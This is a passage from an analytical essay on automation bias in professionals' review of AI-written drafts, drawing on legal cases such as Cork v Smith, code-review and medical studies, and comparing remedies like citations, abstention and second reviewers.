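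Reviewers there did not seem to go easier on work just because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations, provides similar evidence. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that it came from a few people who produce very many changes.

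But the target may have mattered less than the tools. Output rose only slightly when the company announced the goal, while it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. A company with no target could have ended up with just as much unreviewed work if it had not added reviewers. Open-source projects, many of which have no manager to set targets, also leave a lot of work unreviewed. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

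Overload also can't explain the mistakes people make when they have time. Half of the pathologists' harmful switches happened without a countdown. Skitka's students could check a gauge at a glance but still followed wrong instructions.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how extra time affects people who use a chatbot. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay recommending whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust.

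With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.49 on average, and people without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, people who had started without the chatbot tended to do better than those who had it from the start. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the first group's essays but only modestly improved the second group's. The second group also remembered less of the documents. The chatbot's summaries were reliable, so the experiment did not test whether people catch errors. But it suggests that extra time may not help a reviewer much if she has already relied on a finished answer instead of thinking for herself.

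To separate overload from bias, researchers could give lawyers memos with planted errors and randomly vary how many memos each lawyer has to approve in a day and whether she sees the AI's memo or works from the lease alone. If overload is the cause, lawyers with few memos should catch nearly all the errors they would avoid when working alone, but if bias is the cause, they should still miss many of them. A firm that plans to hire more reviewers could learn something similar by adding them to some teams a few months before others and comparing how many planted errors each team catches in the meantime.

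## Does personal responsibility make professionals check?

A partner who signs a wrong memo can lose money, clients or her licence. People often argue that this risk makes AI drafts safe to use, because someone with a lot to lose reads each one before it goes out.

Liability moves part of the client's loss onto the reviewer. In the earlier example, the lawyer bore only 240 of the 2,400 minutes lost to a wrong memo, so a 20-minute check was worth her time only if more than about 12% of the memos were seriously wrong. Suppose she also loses 20,000 minutes (about eight working weeks) to fines, lost clients and paperwork when an error is traced to her, but only one error in 20 is traced. This adds 1,000 minutes to her average loss from a missed error, so checking is worth her time if more than about 2.3% of the memos are seriously wrong.

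Liability can still fail to make a lawyer check if she underestimates the risk of errors. Even if she would bear the whole loss, she won't check memos she believes are almost never wrong.

### Accountability in the simulator

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to justify their actions to someone else. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students worked in a flight simulator with an imperfect automated aid. Some were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for their speed, some for how well they tracked a moving target, and the rest for none of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not.

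This supports the argument for liability, provided that people are held accountable for accuracy. A lawyer may be liable for accuracy while her firm asks her every month only about billed hours. The software company that set a target for accepted changes also, in effect, held its developers accountable for speed.

When Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis of the data. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel responsible. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability on two groups and also drew attention to people who saw themselves as accountable.

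Perhaps the experimenters could add little to the pilots' sense of responsibility, because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. If so, the pilots made their errors despite a strong sense of responsibility. Money has similar limits. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, paying people for right answers reduced the effect of wrong chatbot answers but did not remove it.

Few other studies are available to settle the question. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that most accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little concerns people working with automation.

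The timing of accountability also matters. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more critically if they know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who find out only afterwards, as when a court asks about a false citation, tend to put their effort into defending what they did.

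### Three lawyers and a rule that did not exist

The most detailed public account of a failed check is in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). Mullen, a specialist insolvency judge at the High Court in London, was dealing with a routine request to transfer one insolvency practitioner's cases to others. The draft order also released the outgoing practitioner from liability, and on 20 March 2026 the court asked his successors' solicitors, Pinsent Masons, what power allowed it to grant that release in liquidations.

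A recently qualified solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program replied that rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules gave the court an express power, and later supplied the rule's supposed wording in two sub-paragraphs. The real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply for a transfer, and the quoted words appear nowhere in the rules. The firm sent the false wording to the court in a letter on 30 March.

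| Person | Part in the letter | Missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | Drafted it with the AI program and didn't tell the supervisors | Apparently never opened the rule |
| Partner with over 25 years' experience | Replied at 1.10 pm that it looked "good to go" | Took the quotation at face value |
| Senior associate | Approved it at 2.10 pm | Read it only briefly because the partner had approved it |

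The program's replies had included several instructions to check the wording on the government's legislation website, one of which added that this would take only a few minutes. At 2.27 pm, after both supervisors had approved the letter, Lawyer A asked again for the exact text and received another warning. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation came from, the program's reply wrongly identified Lawyer A as the source. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left the rest of the presentation unchanged and sent the letter at 2.51 pm.

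All three were responsible for the letter, but none of them looked up the rule. The senior associate had once looked for such a power in the Insolvency Act and found none, so she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. Neither supervisor knew AI was involved. Mullen accepted that they might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote a statute only from an authoritative source. So their mistake was trusting a junior colleague too much, and Lawyer A's reliance on the program is the clearer example of automation bias.

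Mullen was surprised to hear of the rule, looked it up and asked the firm to explain. The senior associate now knew that a judge would read the answer closely. Lawyer A told her that the wording was a summary, and she asked for a letter explaining how they had reached it. Lawyer A pasted her instructions into the program, which produced an account of legal reasoning that nobody had done. The senior associate checked the provisions it mentioned and could not see why rule 12.37(5) was among them, but approved the letter. She later told the court that, in the rush to find a solution, she had concentrated on explaining her assumptions about Lawyer A's approach. The partner did not help draft or approve this second letter.

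Mullen criticised the firm and both supervisors publicly, but decided against contempt proceedings. The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judgment makes no final findings of fact, and Lawyer A gave no evidence.

Mullen also pointed out that nobody opposes such applications, so no other lawyer had a reason to look for mistakes. If the judge had trusted the letter too, the court might have issued an order based on the invented rule.

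### Orders that went out unreviewed

Judges have great responsibility for what they sign. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order blocking a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law. Wingate (2025) answered a senator's questions about the use of AI in a letter dated 21 October. According to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile information from the court file, and the court had published an early draft before the usual review.

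In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and the draft also went out before the usual review. FedScoop reports that Neals had already banned generative AI for legal research and drafting opinions, but only verbally until then.

The judges said the drafts skipped the stage at which they would have checked them, so they may have been willing to check. These cases are better evidence about office procedure than about automation bias.

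Wingate's corrected order is harder to explain that way. The state's lawyers had pointed out the errors, and he replaced the order within days. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), the new version still cited an appeals court decision that doesn't seem to exist.

According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Wingate then maintained that the errors were clerical and had not affected his reasoning, and in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, set aside a later order and assigned the case to another judge.

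In February 2026 the same appeals court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained quotations and claims that the cases she cited did not support. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that AI had written much or all of the brief and that she had not verified it. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

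Mullen similarly remarked about the letters that a frank explanation and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit mistakes, but it also means that failing to check has less serious consequences for those who do.

Consultants are responsible to their clients by contract. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report on the system for penalising welfare recipients, under a government contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Much less is publicly known about who checked this draft than about who checked the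 work in the court cases.

In all of these cases, someone outside the team that produced the work found the error. This is partly because errors that a team catches itself rarely become public. For example, if the partner at Pinsent Masons had opened the rule, there would have been no judgment.

### Counting the errors that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such errors. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Lee maintains a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026,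 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026.

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year from 2023 to 2026 (part of the year) | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers with a recorded professional sanction | 116 |
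| Lawyers with a recorded payment of more than $1 | 158 |

These counts include only errors that courts noticed and wrote about. The 361 entries for lawyers in 2026 could represent 722 flawed filings if courts wrote about half of them, or 36,100 if they wrote about one in 100. Neither figure would give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, but those rates measure errors in the tools' answers, not how many errors lawyers missed.

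For the same reason, the larger number of entries for people representing themselves doesn't prove that a professional licence makes people more careful. People representing themselves may use AI more often, or judges may read their filings differently.

The number of lawyers' cases grew even after a widely publicized fine. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after their brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the brief. The fine and publicity did not stop others from making the same mistake, though the numbers might have grown faster without them. More lawyers also started using AI, and Charlotin began collecting cases only in 2025, so his figures for earlier years may be less complete.

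The number of cases has since fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that he attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, it is not evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

Penalties in the American cases are often modest. Only about a fifth of the entries for lawyers record a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, is $3,000. These figures leave out lost clients and damaged reputations, which may matter more to a lawyer.

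Invented cases are also unusually easy to trace. Mondaq describes a problem that is harder to trace, in which AI drafts, summarises and redrafts professional advice until the caveats disappear. The result may be persuasive and mostly accurate, and contain no false citation that a judge could look up. Liability gives a reviewer little reason to catch an error that nobody is likely to trace to her.

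### What professional rules require

English law applies the same standard to AI output and a junior's work. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 decision that Mullen quotes, the High Court held that lawyers who rely on AI research must check it against authoritative sources, and compared this duty to their responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. Solicitors also remain accountable for work others do on their behalf. Pinsent Masons' policy required an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted work in the usual way.

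The American Bar Association reached a similar position in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. The opinion draws on existing duties, including competence, honesty towards courts and the supervision of other lawyers and non-lawyer assistants. Managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advice on model rules, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

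International Standard on Auditing 220 makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for its quality and for directing, supervising and reviewing the team's work. The current version's guidance lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI's recommendation should be prepared to explain why they were confident in it.

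These rules make clear who answers for a mistake, but they don't give a reviewer more time, and they offer little help in deciding which of forty statements to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on that output, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

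For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 goes further and generally requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because the senior associate at Pinsent Masons read the letter less carefully once the partner had approved it.

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same law moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Tools that help judges research and interpret the law can be high-risk, but a chatbot that drafts a memo for a tenant's lawyer normally is not.

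Awareness alone probably has a limited effect, since explaining automation errors to the students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

### Sign-off and blame

Critics argue that human sign-off can shift blame without adding scrutiny. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect the reputations of an automated system and its makers by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control.

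After examining 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. A requirement for human review may therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and let its designers and the agencies that use it escape responsibility. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

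Research on automation gives these critics some support. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that computer aids may weaken users' sense of responsibility. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system. A person could therefore bear all the liability while feeling less responsible than they did without the aid.

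Sign-off still gives someone a reason to check. In the simulator study, students did better when they had to answer for accuracy. Personal responsibility also helps people find out what went wrong. Mullen could trace the invented rule from the first question to the final letter because named solicitors had to give evidence and the firm produced 59 pages of Lawyer A's conversations with the program.

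Both sides can be right about different reviewers. If a developer has to approve twice as many changes in the same hours, holding her responsible for every missed bug comes close to what Elish calls a crumple zone. The supervisors at Pinsent Masons had far more control, because they could have opened a free website and read one paragraph. Mullen held that the pressure they were under did not excuse them.

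Even so, they needed a reason to doubt the quotation. The senior associate told the court that she had not known AI systems could invent such things, and that she was now taking a course on AI.

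## Which changes to the review restore scrutiny?

A course on AI, like the one the senior associate took, would be enough if reviewers accepted wrong drafts mainly because they didn't know that AI makes mistakes. If they know and still don't check, a firm has to change the review itself, for example by changing what the reviewer sees or asking a second person to read the draft.

A good remedy makes reviewers reject more of the wrong output without rejecting much more of the correct output. Many trials measure only one of these effects or combine both in a single score.

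### Warnings and training

Lawyer A sent the false rule to the court despite several reminders from the AI program to check the wording. Such reminders come with both right and wrong answers, so they give a reader no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

More specific warnings can fail too. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which a computer praised people as they played a guessing game. Players who knew the praise was unrelated to how well they were doing still rated their performance higher than players who got generic feedback. In a study from March 2026, people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while software offered biased autocomplete suggestions, and their opinions moved towards the bias. Neither warning them beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards made a difference. In a third study, where people used ChatGPT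 to answer law school admission questions, those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

These studies measured opinions and self-assessment, so they don't show that a lawyer who has heard about invented statutes will fail to check whether a statute exists. In Skitka's simulator, explaining automation errors to participants reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

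The doctors in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, and planted errors still made their reasoning less accurate. If a missed error wastes a 40-hour working week, as in the lease example, a course of that length is worthwhile when it prevents at least one missed error for every two people who take it. That is a modest requirement for people who approve hundreds of drafts a year, but no trial has shown that a course meets it.

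Seeing an AI make mistakes seems to change people's behaviour more than hearing that it can. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people came to rely less on an always-wrong model only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later, though Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from three wrong suggestions at the start. A course could have people look for errors in realistic drafts. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's limitations, followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

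Showing reviewers proof of an AI's errors reduces their reliance on it, so their belief in its accuracy matters. However, a general warning rarely seems to change that belief enough to help much.

### Explanations

Adding explanations so that reviewers can check an AI's reasoning can make them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found this effect in people who judged whether product reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

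Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* later proposed that this is because an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. Many explanations show which words or features influenced the AI, but not whether its answer is correct. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments were an exception, because a wrong route visibly went through a wall.

Research on doctors mostly agrees with Fok and Weld. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors. In their review, Liu and colleagues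 conclude that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

These results support the view that reviewers save effort, because explanations help when they make checking easier. They also support the view that a finished look lowers scrutiny, because an explanation that can't be checked still makes an answer look better justified.

### Cited sources

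A citation should make checking easier, because the reviewer can compare the claim with the source. For the 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered without help. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

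The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across the 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
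| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer gave it up about two-thirds of the time when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk.

The same table also shows under-reliance on the AI. In the 144 cases with a supporting source, the AI was right in 121 and the physicians were right in 101 (93 + 8), so they would have done better by always following the AI. Even when no source seemed to support it, the AI was right in 50 of 75 cases and the physicians in only 40. The citations helped the physicians decide when to trust the AI, but the physicians still overruled it too often.

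The evidence that citations caused any of this is weak, mainly because every physician saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the same answers without them. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to agree may have rated them more generously. Two of the cells contain only 23 and 25 decisions.

A genuine source can also mislead because the AI system chooses which sources to show. Suppose the lease memo quotes a clause that sets the notice period at 60 days, but a later letter between landlord and tenant changed it to 90. A lawyer who compares the memo with the clause will find that they match. The memo makes this check easy, but she also needs to check the rest of the file for anything else about notice.

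### Recording a view first

A forced first judgement requires the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the AI's output, which gives her something to compare with it. For example, if she is reviewing a memo about a lease and has written down 90 days where the memo has 60, she has a reason to check the lease.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people were asked to make meals healthier by swapping an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. All three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

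People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A firm that introduces such a design may therefore help its most careful reviewers most, while the rest try to avoid it.

This result supports the claim that a finished answer can replace a person's own reasoning. It is less direct evidence that people defer to machines more than to colleagues, since a trainee's finished memo might have the same effect.

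People who record their own view first may still abandon it when it is right. Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's answer. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times (35%). Those 17 switches were 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

### When the AI goes first

People who see a number or an answer before forming their own view tend to settle closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The anchor doesn't have to be informative. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the result influenced their choice. An AI's diagnosis is a much more plausible anchor, and many designers therefore expect people to think more independently if they form their own view before seeing it.

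In a 2026 trial with 70 American physicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues directly tested whether it matters who answers first, the physician or the AI. One group saw the diagnoses and suggested next steps of a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered first using ordinary reference sources, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them. Two graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

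| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point difference in scores and the difference in time could both easily be due to chance. Everett and colleagues explain that the 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the initial answers of those who went first, not from a separate group that never saw the AI.

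On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. Answering first therefore didn't improve the physicians' decisions, and may have made them worse. The AI alone averaged 87%, so being drawn towards its answers would usually have helped physicians. Nobody planted errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence on whether answering first helps physicians catch a wrong diagnosis.

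Other medical research also gives little reason to insist that the person go first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), accuracy improved substantially whether physicians diagnosed first or worked with the AI throughout. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that participants named the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with feedback from a language model and 37.2% without it, and that the feedback rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. But these are overall scores, and when an AI is usually right, any arrangement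 that gets people to accept more of its answers will tend to score well, even if more of its errors get through.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians influenced the AI. When the AI had seen the three initial diagnoses that a physician in the physician-first group gave for a case, its own list included all three in 48% of the sampled cases, against 3% when it had not seen them. This happened although the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. A physician could easily mistake the resulting agreement for confirmation.

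A reviewer can keep her own view from influencing the AI's answer by writing that view down where the AI can't access it and giving the AI only the facts. This adds almost no time beyond forming the view, which could take a minute for a diagnosis but two hours for a legal memo if she researched the whole question. She could instead write down only the few points on which an error would do serious harm.

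### Showing where the doubt lies

Developers could have the system state its uncertainty to help reviewers decide which sentences to check. Stated uncertainty helped people in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists. AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure.

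A system can also mark doubtful passages within a draft. Suppose one of the memo's 40 statements is wrong and the lawyer has time to check ten. If she chooses them at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the error. If the system highlights ten statements and includes the wrong one 80% of the time, checking those raises her chance to 80%. If the highlights are no better than random, her chance is still 25%, but she may feel sure of the other 30 statements. Highlights also can't mark a fact that the memo leaves out.

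In an experiment led by Helena Vasconcelos, 30 programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when an AI tool highlighted the parts of its code that people were most likely to change. Highlighting the parts that the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences that began in January 2026, gives physicians the model's overall accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the same physicians get both, the trial can't show which one makes a difference.

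Flagging the uncertain parts of AI output fits the view that reviewers save effort sensibly, because it lets them spend their time where an error is more likely. The flags also partly replace the rough patches that would show a partner where to look in a trainee's memo.

### Leaving some questions unanswered

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, instead of expressing doubt. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed 455 online participants who each made eight personal-finance decisions. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

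One group received no AI advice on two of the decisions in the middle of the session. Participants had read that the AI would offer advice only when it was likely to help, but the researchers randomly chose which decisions went without advice. The other group received advice every time. Wolczynski and colleagues then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both received advice.

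| How participants rated their own financial skill | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% ("experts") | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention had a more positive effect on people who saw themselves as experts than on others, and the difference was statistically significant. The fall among the others could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not explain the pattern, so their opinion of their own skill seems to matter more here than the skill itself.

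Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI, rather than making them more receptive than they were at the start. On decisions they had initially got wrong, both groups accepted its advice at similar rates before the first gap (61% with abstention and 57% without). Afterwards, the rates were 67% with abstention and 41% without.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against their own view. Experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The comparison group also received two recommendations for another option even when their own choice was equally good. Experts may have tired of these unnecessary corrections, although the number of disagreements didn't predict how much advice they later accepted.

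All of the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was never a mistake. The result supports the view that people who consider themselves experts trust good advice too little, but it doesn't show whether abstention helps anyone catch errors. In a draft, abstention might help by showing the reviewer where to check. If a memo includes the line "I could not find a notice clause in this lease" instead of an invented 60-day notice period, the lawyer knows to check the lease.

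### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first missed, but only if the two don't miss the same errors. If each finds 70% of serious errors and their misses are unrelated, the two together will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 errors are ones neither can find, perhaps because the letter that changed the notice period is missing from the file. Each finds 70 of the other 80, which is still 70% of the total. Together they miss the 20 hidden errors and about one of the others (80 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1.25), or about 21% of the total.

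Whether a second review is worth the time depends on whether the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose 5% of memos contain a serious error that wastes 2,400 minutes. A second reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's saves 25 minutes per memo, while one who tends to miss the same errors saves about 10. If the second review takes 20 minutes, it is worthwhile only when the reviewers' misses are unrelated.

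Reviewers can also share errors because they trust each other. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons barely read the letter once the partner had approved it. A second person should therefore work from the evidence without knowing the first person's decision. Someone still has to decide who is right when the two disagree, but Bokov and colleagues cite research on medical second opinions in which it wasn't always possible to tell which was more accurate.

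Another AI is a much cheaper second reviewer than a person, but it may have learned from similar data and make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An AI reviewer can also defer to another tool, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines in language models that use conventional scanning software to look for security flaws in code.

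Several AIs can discuss a case before they report. Bokov and colleagues had models write separate opinions as different medical specialists, then combine them through several rounds of review. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria, but the scorer was a language model calibrated against physicians' ratings. Bokov and colleagues also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority opinion. A reviewer would learn more from seeing where the AIs disagreed than from a joint report that leaves the disagreements out.

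### The price in good drafts

Remedies that simply make reviewers more suspicious also lead them to reject more sound drafts, and this problem grows as the AI improves. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers reject half of those and 5% of the sound drafts. If a warning raises those rates to 60% and 8%, reviewers catch two more flawed drafts but reject about 29 more sound ones.

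If each missed error wastes a week and each needless rejection wastes two hours, the warning saves 80 hours and wastes about 58. If a needless rejection wastes three hours, the warning wastes about 88 hours, more than it saves. These figures are invented, but they show why a trial should count rejected good output as well as accepted errors.

Citations and stated doubt carry the clearest risk of making people reject correct answers, because those answers can seem unsupported or unsure. Second reviewers also reject some correct answers by mistake. The evidence is less certain for asking people to answer before they see the AI's output. Physicians who did so in Everett's trial made worse final decisions, but nobody showed that they had rejected good advice. Explanations tend to make people accept more answers, right or wrong.

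| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost | Strength of evidence | Makes people reject good output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Students followed 43% of wrong instructions instead of 64%, but missed just as many unannounced events | Almost nothing for a warning, 20 hours for the doctors' course | Weak: an old simulator study, and no untrained group among the doctors | Not known |
| Explanations | More acceptance of right and wrong answers, unless they make checking easier | Time to read them | Moderate: several experiments agree | No, usually the reverse |
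| Cited sources | With apparent support, physicians adopted 77% of right answers instead of 34%, but kept their own right answer in 35% of cases instead of 92% | Time to read the sources | Weak: 46 physicians and no group without citations | Yes, when no source seems to support it |
| Recording a view first | Less over-reliance than with explanations alone | Extra effort, and users dislike it | Moderate: a randomised experiment, but with lay people | Possibly |
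| Physician before AI, not after | 82% against 85%, which could be chance | About a minute per case | Moderate on overall accuracy, very weak on catching errors | Possibly |
| Stated doubt and highlights | People told right from wrong better when wording matched the model's confidence, and well-chosen highlights sped up editing | The system must know where it is likely to be wrong | Weak to moderate: few tests on professional drafts | Yes, when a right answer sounds unsure |
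| Abstention | Acceptance of sound advice rose by 15 points among self-rated experts and fell by 5 among others, which could be chance | Reviewers get less help | Weak: one experiment, with no wrong advice | Possibly, among people who don't see themselves as experts |
| Second reviewer | Pairs in the simulator did no better than individuals | Up to twice the review time, or little if the reviewer is an AI | Weak for people and for AI | Yes, if either reviewer can reject a draft |

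## Reviewing a generated draft: a worked example

The trials described so far tested these remedies one at a time, but a reviewer can combine several. Suppose a lawyer has 30 minutes to review a 12-page AI-written memo on whether a company can leave its office lease early. The memo makes 40 factual claims. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Minutes | What she does | What it can catch |
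|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Writes down the answer she expects and the issues the memo must cover, before she opens it | A wrong conclusion that reads well |
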